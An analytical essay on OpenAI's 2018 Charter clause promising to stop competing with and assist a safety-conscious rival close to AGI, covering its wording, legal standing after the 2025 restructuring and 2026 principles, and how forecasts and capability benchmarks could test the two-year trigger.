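# Judging whether a rival is close to AGI: OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

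## OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause and where it stands

In April 2018 OpenAI published a statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. As an example of when this would apply, the Charter gives a project with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

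To keep this promise, somebody (the judge) has to estimate how likely a competing project (the rival) is to build AGI within two years. Nobody has built AGI, so the judge has no past case to calibrate against. The rival also has commercial reasons to hide some of what it can do and to exaggerate the rest.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is demanding because the systems must do better than people rather than match them, and must work without a person directing each step. It also makes no exception for manual work. Other people use the term more loosely. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* gives a common version: AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. It adds that the exact definition has blurred since 2018. A chief executive who announces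 that AGI is near may therefore mean something quite different from what someone judging by the Charter would mean.

The plausible rivals are the other frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and Google. (A model is the trained program underneath a product like ChatGPT.) Developers usually finish a model some time before they sell access to it, and in the meantime they test it and use it in-house. They never sell some models at all. Outsiders can use and measure the released models, but mostly not the internal ones. The clause depends on what the rival will manage over the next two years, and the internal models are better evidence of that.

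### The wording, phrase by phrase

OpenAI first gives the reason for its promise, a worry about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". When two developers are nearly level, each month one spends on safety testing is a month lost to the other, so both test less than they would like. If the one behind stops competing and lends its people and computers to the leader, the leader has time for that testing. A late judgment that a rival is close to AGI is therefore nearly useless. A judge who waits for certainty will get it at about the time the rival has AGI, and by then the rival has either done the safety work or skipped it.

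The remedy also suits a race between two developers better than a race among five. If OpenAI stopped competing and helped the leader while three other companies remained close behind, the leader would have more staff and computers but not obviously more time.

The clause also requires the rival project to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and OpenAI defines neither term. In AI research, "aligned" usually describes a system that acts as people intend. Applied to a project, "value-aligned" presumably refers to the people who run it and what they want AGI for. The obvious standard for them is the Charter's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, though OpenAI does not name it as the standard. Both conditions matter a great deal in practice. If OpenAI thought a rival careless, the promise would not apply even if the rival were a year away from AGI, and the race would continue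 against the competitor one would least want to hurry. The conditions are also the easiest excuse for OpenAI if it would rather not stop, because almost any company has done something that a critic could call unsafe, whereas closeness to AGI can be at least partly measured.

"Comes close" is a statement about the future. The summary accompanying AGORA's *OpenAI Charter*, a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, paraphrases the phrase as "nearing completion", which is stricter than OpenAI's own example of better-than-even odds of success within two years. A project that meets OpenAI's example may have no system that resembles AGI, only a rate of progress that makes one likely in that time. If OpenAI acted as soon as the odds passed one half, and its estimates were accurate, it should expect almost half of the projects it stood down for to miss the two-year mark. Such a miss would not show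 that the judgment was wrong.

"Before we do" adds an ambiguous comparison. It might mean that the rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI comes close, or that the rival is on course to build AGI before OpenAI builds it. Suppose the rival passes even odds in March and OpenAI, which is improving faster, passes them in June. The promise took effect in March under the first reading, but may never take effect under the second. A slow judge can also change the answer, because three months of deliberation are enough for OpenAI to come close as well. Under either reading, the judge needs to estimate OpenAI's position as well as the rival's, and only OpenAI has the information for that.

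The clause promises both stopping and assisting, but two recent slowdowns involved only stopping. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relies here on TechCrunch, says Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks. It also says OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its own most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Charter would also require OpenAI to assist a competitor, at the moment when that competitor's lead was largest.

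The clause leaves open how much OpenAI would hand over, and OpenAI writes that it will settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". Assistance could mean lending researchers, computing power or safety techniques. Stopping could mean ending the training of new models, or closing the whole business that competes with the rival's, including ChatGPT. The rival would also have to agree, and it may not want a competitor's engineers working there. The wording does not settle whether OpenAI would stop before negotiating or keep competing until the terms were ready. If OpenAI may compete while it negotiates, the clause is closer to a promise to open talks.

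OpenAI gives better-than-even odds of AGI within two years only as an example of when the promise applies, writing that "a typical triggering condition might be" those odds. Proving that a rival had a 60% chance of AGI within two years would therefore not prove that OpenAI was in breach, since OpenAI could answer that the case was not typical. OpenAI could also decide to stand down at 30% if the rival was trustworthy and the race looked dangerous enough. Still, better-than-even odds within two years is the only figure OpenAI has offered, so it makes a reasonable working definition of the trigger, the condition that brings the promise into force, and a judge who departs from it should explain why.

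Some of this looseness is defensible. In 2018 OpenAI could not know whether the rival would be a company, a university or a government programme, and a struggling developer could have exploited a rigid rule by overstating its progress to get OpenAI's help. But under the Charter's heading "Technical leadership", OpenAI also holds that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that believes this will always have a principled reason to keep competing a little longer instead of stopping to help a rival.

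### What OpenAI left out

The clause has no judge. "We commit" leaves the decision with OpenAI, which is the party that would lose most by a positive answer. Elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It does not connect that promise to this decision, although it is hard to think of one with a larger conflict in it. (Several bodies could take the role, among them the nonprofit's safety committee.)

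The clause also sets no standard of evidence. "Better than even" is a probability threshold, and the wording does not distinguish a 51% estimate based on a careful audit from one based on a hunch.

The rival also doesn't owe OpenAI any information. This information gap has probably grown since 2018, for a reason OpenAI foresaw. In the Charter's last section, the company says that it publishes most of its research but expects safety and security concerns to reduce this. If rivals reason the same way, there will be less public information to judge them by as AGI gets closer, which is when the decision matters most.

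Finally, OpenAI set no date for a review and no limit on how long one may take. A six-month inquiry would use up a quarter of a two-year window. Perhaps worse, without a schedule nobody has to ask whether a rival is close to AGI, so OpenAI could break its promise without ever deciding to.

### Whether the clause binds OpenAI

For several years the Charter had legal force inside OpenAI. From 2019 the company's business ran through a subsidiary under the full management control of its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, quoted the subsidiary's operating agreement in a May 2025 letter to the Attorneys General of California and Delaware. Under that agreement, the company's duty to the mission and the principles in the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The stop-and-assist clause is part of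 one of those principles, "Long-term safety". State attorneys general supervise nonprofit boards, so they could in principle have forced the nonprofit to make its subsidiary comply.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its nonprofit a separate charity and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. By default, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests, and only large shareholders can enforce the purpose in court. Not For Private Gain wrote that there was no reported case of any doing so. The group marked the fate of the stop-and-assist commitment as unknown. It asked the Attorneys General to have the new company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document filed with the state, give directors a primary duty to the mission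 and the Charter.

The Attorneys General did not get that, but they attached conditions when they let the restructuring go ahead in late October 2025, and each office addressed the Charter in one sentence. Paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum of understanding with OpenAI requires that the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, "will publish the 'OpenAI Charter,'" which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the corporation's commitment to the nonprofit's mission "will include the PBC using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'".

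California's wording requires OpenAI to publish the principles, which it can do by keeping a web page online, while Delaware's press release describes a duty to use them. A company that ignored a rival's approach to AGI would arguably breach a duty to use the principles. In California's wording, the part about using them reads more like a description of the document, although the Attorney General did rely on the company's representations in agreeing not to object. The press release is only a summary, though, and the formal Delaware text may well be closer to California's, since Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites Delaware's formal statement and California's paragraph 4 together for the same phrase, "the principles the PBC will use".

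Neither office mentions the stop-and-assist clause in these sentences. The California memorandum also has no explicit protection against edits to the Charter. Paragraph 7 lists the changes that need the nonprofit's written approval, and paragraph 19 lists those that require 21 days' notice to the Attorney General. Changes to the OpenAI Charter are on neither list. Paragraph 19 does refer to a "PBC Delaware charter", but that is the certificate of incorporation. Paragraph 4 identifies the OpenAI Charter by its web address and gives no date, so it could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI puts on that page.

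Another paragraph may matter more than the verbs. It requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not the financial interests of shareholders. It is unclear whether standing down for a rival counts as such an issue. The Charter's heading suggests that it does, and so does OpenAI's stated reason for the promise. But the memorandum describes the work of the nonprofit's safety committee in terms of how the company develops and deploys its own models, up to halting a release. Giving up the business to help a competitor is a far bigger decision, as investors' lawyers would surely argue. The directors could take the enormous cost to shareholders into account only if standing down is not a safety issue.

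In November 2025, the group Not For Private Gain welcomed the condition on the Charter, quoting a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office who called it "one of the key concessions that we got". It concluded that OpenAI had recommitted itself to stop and assist. But it held that the commitment would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. The certificate contains the mission and the rule about safety and security issues, but not the Charter.

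These are the views of campaigners who opposed the restructuring, and no court has ruled on them, but the distinction seems right. The old operating agreement bound the company itself to the Charter's principles, whereas OpenAI now has obligations to two state officials. Those obligations are still useful. California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, neither side can end it alone, and senior people from the corporation have to be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. An Attorney General who wanted to know whether OpenAI had considered the clause could ask at one of those meetings. A rival has no such standing, because it is not a party to the memorandum. Whether OpenAI keeps the promise depends mostly on its own directors and on how much two elected officials and their successors care.

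### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new list of the principles that guide the company's work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) names democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It keeps the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but it does not include the promise to stop competing or mention the Charter.

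The closest match to the old clause comes under resilience, where Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI goes further with its own work. This is broader than the clause because it does not depend on anyone being ahead, so it could apply to a race between equals, where the 2018 wording gives little help. It is also weaker, because OpenAI would resume its own work after collaborating and nobody would stop competing.

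The Charter page still carried the stop-and-assist clause, word for word, in a copy of 16 August 2026, almost four months after OpenAI published the new list of principles that several press accounts treated as a replacement. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) describes the five commitments as replacing the Charter, and correctly counts twelve mentions of AGI in the old text and two in the new one. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes Altman as "rewriting his company's principles". index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* quotes the clause in full, calls the new position a "180-degree shift" and points out that sharing progress and stepping aside are both gone. This is an accurate description of the April post, but it does not show that OpenAI withdrew the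 clause.

OpenAI may have kept the Charter online partly because it undertook to publish it in its agreement with California. Taking the page down would plainly breach that agreement, while publishing a second list next to it would not. OpenAI now describes the Charter and Altman's list in much the same way. The Charter sets out what OpenAI calls "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission", and in its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) states that its work is "guided by five core principles" and lists Altman's five. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026 on limits for superintelligence, does not mention the Charter either. Altman promised in April that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but his post does not do this for the stop-and-assist clause. It neither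 announces a change to the Charter nor explains how the two lists fit together. The promise is part of his adaptability principle, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* read as reserving the right to change course.

The clause still stands if the Charter is read as holding the standing commitments and the newer post the day-to-day priorities, but the first of the new principles is in tension with it. Altman wants to prevent a small handful of companies from controlling superintelligence, and prefers power spread widely. If OpenAI stood down and put its resources behind the leading developer, there would be one fewer strong company at the front. OpenAI's view of the field had already changed by May 2025, when it explained the end of its caps on investors' profits by contrasting the days when there might be "one dominant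 AGI effort" with "a world of many great AGI companies". The clause makes obvious sense when one effort dominates, but when there are many strong companies, OpenAI can argue that standing down would help nobody, and its leaders may believe it.

Other provisions that once attached consequences to AGI have disappeared. Not For Private Gain noted with regret that the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI in the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft had a clause that depended on reaching AGI, defined almost exactly as in the Charter, and The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that the latest terms had removed it. The stop-and-assist clause is now one of the few public commitments that would require OpenAI to decide how close anyone is to AGI. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to disclose how it would put the clause into practice, but Altman's post the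 following April doesn't address this.

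## Stating the trigger as a question with an answer

Two people could not settle a bet on OpenAI's phrase "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Metaculus, a forecasting website, once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. That question had a definite answer (no) because it specified a company, an action, and a deadline. OpenAI's phrase gives only the odds and the length of the period, so the judge has to decide what counts as success, whose success it is, and when the two years start.

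### Which event counts

The Charter's definition of AGI is the natural starting point because it appears in the same document as the promise, but nobody can check it as written. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, occupations, hours worked or wages paid. Software that handled only office work well would do better on a count of wages than on a count of hours, because office workers tend to earn more. "Outperform humans" doesn't specify whether the humans are typical workers or the best in the trade, and it puts no limit on cost. AI also changes which work is valuable. Once a machine translates documents for almost nothing, translation is no longer worth much, and the valuable work that remains is increasingly the work that people still do better. A judge should therefore value all work at the wages of a fixed past year.

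The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, has written a similar definition that fills most of these gaps. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' forecasts of when a commercially available system will outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves as true if more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. This definition is stricter than the Charter's because it covers every such occupation, while the Charter requires only most work, but more lenient because it leaves out manual work. Requiring the system to be on sale is a defect here, because OpenAI's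 promise concerns building AGI.

Other researchers measure abilities instead of work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and weight them equally. A score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

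This test would appeal to a judge because anyone with access to a model can run the tasks by hand, and because its 33 authors include both Yoshua Bengio, who worries a great deal about advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current methods. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could reach 100% without any of the specialist know-how that people are paid for. A system could also meet the Charter's definition while scoring well below 100%, since one that judged music poorly might still outperform people at most paid work.

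The remaining substitutes concern AI development itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Full automation of AI research is a bigger step, because the models would also have to choose the questions, design the experiments and judge the results. OpenAI has claimed only an early stage of this. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

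Both milestones matter to a judge because a developer that reached either one might start improving its models much faster, leaving less time for safety work. But they are poor definitions of success, because a company could automate all its programming and research and still have systems that couldn't run a hospital ward or a law firm. The automated coder milestone also depends on a hypothetical preference, and a company might keep engineers it doesn't need for many other reasons. The AI Futures Project itself reserves the term AGI for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A judge who treated the automated coder as success would trigger the promise earlier than the Charter requires, though it would still be a useful warning.

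*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of definition matters. It checks a claim that AI enthusiasts often make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human ability tests, on the efficiency of learning new skills, and on graded levels of capability. Under economic definitions, which include the Charter's, Aguilera Briones could not reach a verdict without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is more a demonstration than a result. He recommends asking who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, and who may revise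 it, and this advice still seems sound.

OpenAI benefits from a loose definition of AGI when it describes its own products and from a strict one when it judges a rival's. Whoever judges a rival's progress therefore needs to fix the definition before looking at any company, and use the same one for all of them.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The vagueness of the term "AGI" began to matter in practice on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports him saying that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. When reporters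 asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler relays from The New Stack.

One of the launch's headline numbers came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to pick up any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what information it can keep between moves. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels with that harness, which is close to what ARC Prize means by human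 efficiency.

Even so, ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its games have fixed rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the world. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

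Brockman and ARC Prize barely contradict each other, because he was giving a personal impression and ARC Prize was describing what a test could support. Neither was applying the Charter's definition. The nearest thing OpenAI has to a test of that definition is GDPval, its benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software engineer who is openly cynical about the launch, points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both the announcement and the accompanying safety document. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* also notes the omission. A high score would not have settled whether the model met the definition, since GDPval consists of one-off tasks and most jobs last for months or years. Still, the launch provided very little evidence for anyone judging by the Charter.

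### Where current forecasts fall

A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A better-than-even chance within two years therefore means a median less than two years away, so a judge can check the trigger using a forecast's median. The trigger can also be converted to a yearly chance. If the chance of success is *p* in each year, given no earlier success, the chance of failing two years in a row is (1 − *p*)². That falls below one half, meeting the trigger, when *p* is above about 29%.

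The yearly chance may not be constant, and probably isn't if AI is speeding up its own development. A rival with a 15% chance in the first year would need about 41% in the second to reach even odds over the two years. The trigger could then be met while success in the coming year still looked unlikely.

The medians below come from forecasts made in 2026. The last column gives the answer for a judge asking in late 2026, with a two-year window that ends in late 2028.

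| Event | Forecaster | Median | Within two years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus users | 3 September 2027 | Yes |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | mid-2028 | Yes |
| Automated coder | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | mid-2030 | No |
| "First general" AI | Metaculus users | 8 November 2030 | No |
| AI better than top professionals in all non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | No |
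| The same | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | No |

The two Metaculus medians, both from late October 2026, are more than three years apart, although both questions have "general" in their names. The harder question requires a single system to pass several tests. One is a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to expose the machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. Longterm Wiki lists the others, which include exams in academic subjects and coding, and assembling a model Ferrari from a kit. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers nonprofit, argues that this question is too strict because it includes robotics, and too loose because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. The Charter is strict about autonomy but doesn't mention physical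 assembly, so even this median is only a rough guide to when a system would meet the Charter's definition.

The median also moves quickly. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours put it at 2033 for the harder question, roughly seven years away. By late October it was four years away. Another eight months like those would bring it within the two-year threshold, but it had moved later in the year before February, so the trend may not continue. Forecasters already put the chance of success by late March 2028 at one in four, so their chance for late 2028 is probably around 30%.

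The dates for the automated coder depend heavily on a quantity that people dispute. The table gives the forecasts of April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his median forward from late 2029. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) has Lifland moving his from early 2032. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become slightly earlier again. Its simplest method starts from the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, which Kokotajlo puts at 2 times. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives roughly May 2028. If the speed-up today were only 1.2 times, the top of the range that the research nonprofit METR found in a study of its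 own, the same sum would take about 33 months and end in the spring of 2029, outside the window. (METR thinks its figures were too low, because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part.)

The group offers two further checks. If progress continued at 75% of the pace in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Its full model gives a 70% chance that the coder arrives by January 2030. Brendan, a third forecaster in the group, lowers this to 60% because he thinks the model is too confident. All of these dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so they are too early as predictions in a year when OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their training. A judge can still use them to see how close a rival could get if nothing slowed it down.

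The Forecasting Research Institute's medians are so far beyond 2028 that no adjustment to the arithmetic would matter. They also assume that the event happens before 2100, which the panelists gave an 80% chance. Counting the chance that it doesn't would push the median later than 2050. The panel's dates may be too late, though. It answered in April and May 2026, before Astra. The median expert forecast that, by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a skilled human 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, with more than seven months of the year left. An error of that kind on a coding benchmark might move the 2050 date by years, but hardly by the two decades needed for a "yes".

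Small differences in wording can produce gaps just as large. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same event.

Only the forecasts for events easier than AGI in the Charter's sense give a "yes". Those for harder definitions give a "no", by margins of two to more than twenty years. From these forecasts, a judge who follows the Charter would conclude that the trigger was not met in late 2026. I would trust the direction of those margins more than their size, because none of the forecasters was asked about the Charter's definition.

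### Whose success, and from what date

All of these forecasts are about the first system built by anyone, but the clause is about one particular rival. No single company can be likelier to build AGI by a given date than the whole field is. If the answer is "no" for the field, it is therefore "no" for every rival, but a "yes" for the field doesn't settle the answer for any one of them. Forecasters have done little work on this narrower question. The Metaculus question on who will develop the first AGI has 98 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the question on when.

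Dividing the overall chance of AGI among companies requires deciding what "success" means. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three developers are equally placed. If success means being first, each has a chance of about 23%, and none meets the trigger. If it means building AGI within two years, whether or not others have done so, each might have a 60% chance, because the three use similar methods and chips, and whatever lets one succeed would probably let the others succeed soon after. All three would then meet the trigger. The second meaning fits the Charter better, because "before we do" already covers the order of arrival, and the first meaning would count it twice.

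The starting date can also change the answer. The two years should run from the day the judge answers, and the evidence will be older than that. If a model that a rival finished in June suggests that AGI was then 26 months away, and the judge decides in December, only 20 months remain and the answer is "yes". The choice of end date matters too. Metaculus dates its events by when a developer has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" a system. If a rival tested AGI in-house for six months before announcing it, a public announcement 28 months away would mean the rival had built it within 22 months.

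With these choices, the trigger becomes something like this: is it more likely than not that, within 24 months of today, this rival will have finished training a system that does more than half of all paid work, weighted by 2025 wages, better than the typical person paid to do it, without step-by-step human direction? Another judge might choose a different year or way of counting and still have a question with a yes-or-no answer.

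### "Before we do" when several rivals are equally close

A rival could pass that test while OpenAI was even further ahead, so "before we do" needs its own question: is this rival more likely than not to build AGI before OpenAI does? The comparison is with OpenAI alone. Suppose two rivals each have a 40% chance of being first and OpenAI has 20%. Neither rival is more likely than not to be first, but each is ahead of OpenAI.

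Brockman's remarks raise the possibility that the promise has already lapsed without OpenAI having to announce it. If Astra is AGI, OpenAI has already built it, so no rival can come close "before we do". A judge who rejects that conclusion has to apply the same standard to OpenAI's models as to the rival's.

The trigger is harder to apply when developers are tied. Suppose two developers have made the same promise and each has a 60% chance of reaching AGI within two years. If closeness alone triggers the promise, each must stop and help the other. But each would then be helping a project that had just stopped, so neither would still have a 60% chance, and both would be free to start again. Only an agreement about which one continues could end the cycle.

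Giving priority to the developer that crossed the line first would avoid this in theory, but in practice a judge could not tell which one that was. If a developer's odds rise by three points a month and the judge's estimate could be off by ten points either way, the estimated crossing date could be off by more than three months in each direction, which is longer than many leads.

If the trigger compares the rival with OpenAI, the rival must be more likely than not to finish first. An exact tie doesn't meet that condition, so nobody has to stop. Unfortunately, that leaves two closely matched developers racing each other, which is the situation OpenAI said it was worried about.

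The Charter binds only OpenAI, which creates a different difficulty. If three rivals were equally close to AGI and all slightly ahead of OpenAI, it would owe assistance to each of them, although the clause uses the singular "this project". OpenAI could help the most careful of the three, using the requirement that a project be value-aligned and safety-conscious to break the tie. Or it could share safety research with all three without lending any of them its computers. Either course would fit the Charter's statement that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome".

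The most workable reading probably requires a lead long enough to be useful. A lead of a few weeks would be gone before lawyers could finish drafting the terms. A judge could ask whether the rival is likely to reach AGI at least, say, six months before OpenAI. If the lead is shorter, the sensible response is an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, which the Charter's "case-by-case agreements" would allow but do not require.

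## What releases, papers and leaders' statements show

Most people who want to know whether a rival is close to AGI have only public material to go on. In March 2026 an essayist named Lumiste used such material to argue that OpenAI's own promise already required it to stop competing. Lumiste cited the AGI timelines published by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which were short enough to fit the Charter's two-year example. To show that rivals were ahead, Lumiste used a public ranking of chatbots that placed OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.4, behind models from Anthropic and Google.

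Altman's timelines are weak evidence that a rival is close to AGI, though citing them is a good debating move because OpenAI can hardly dismiss an estimate by its own chief executive. His dates presumably describe AGI in general, or AGI at OpenAI, and neither gives the chance that Anthropic or Google will build it. If he expected OpenAI to get there first, his timelines would even count against triggering the clause, which applies only to a project that comes close "before we do".

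The ranking records which released chatbots users prefer, and people may prefer an answer because it is friendly or neatly laid out. A preference between two answers is also weak evidence of whether a model could run a project for a month without supervision. A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gave the opposite order at the time. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.4 at 156.5 points and its stronger Pro version at 158.6, against 155.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 154.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

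Even if the ranking had been right, it would not have shown that AGI was close, because a company can lead the field while AGI is still fifteen years away. Lumiste would also need a reason to think the leader had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years, and Altman's timelines are the only part of the argument that could provide one.

### Comparing released models

The ECI is the most convenient public measure for comparing developers, because it puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it from several dozen benchmarks, assuming that each model has a single underlying capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The model's expected score on a benchmark is then σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose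 capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half marks. Epoch AI picks the values that best fit the actual scores, and sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress. The table uses that rate to convert each developer's gap behind the leader into months. It covers releases up to 2 August 2026.

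| Developer | Best released model | ECI | 90% interval | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | 6.7 |
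| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (July) | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 | 7.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 | 7.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 (July) | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 | 7.4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were about three weeks apart, but each score was uncertain by about three points either way, or more than two and a half months. If the errors in two scores are independent, a gap is unlikely to be chance only once it reaches roughly four and a half points, or nearly four months. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September and presented as the start of an era, scores 167 on Epoch AI's scale. That is about four and a half points above Fable 5, so even this gap is only about at that threshold.

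A second index disagrees about the size of that jump. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models for their buyers, put Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September, at 53 points each. By November Anthropic led that index again. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 points and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. (Artificial Analysis was moving to a new version of its index in stages, so the 53 and the 65 may not be comparable.)

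Google's place in the August table shows how such comparisons can mislead. It was almost seven months behind Anthropic, and behind two Chinese companies, largely because it had released only small, cheap models since February. Three months later it had a model near the top. Google can't have made up seven months of research in that time, so part of the gap must have come from its release schedule.

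A six-month lead, long enough for OpenAI's help to be useful, would be about seven points on the ECI. The index could detect a lead of that size among released models, but it can't measure distance to AGI, because no ECI score corresponds to AGI. If Epoch AI reported that a rival was 20 points ahead of everyone else, a judge would still have to work out what that lead meant for most paid work.

### Time horizons and real work

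METR's time horizons look more promising for that purpose, because METR measures them in hours of human work. In March, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 software tasks from some 80 families. METR establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, then has the model attempt it. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

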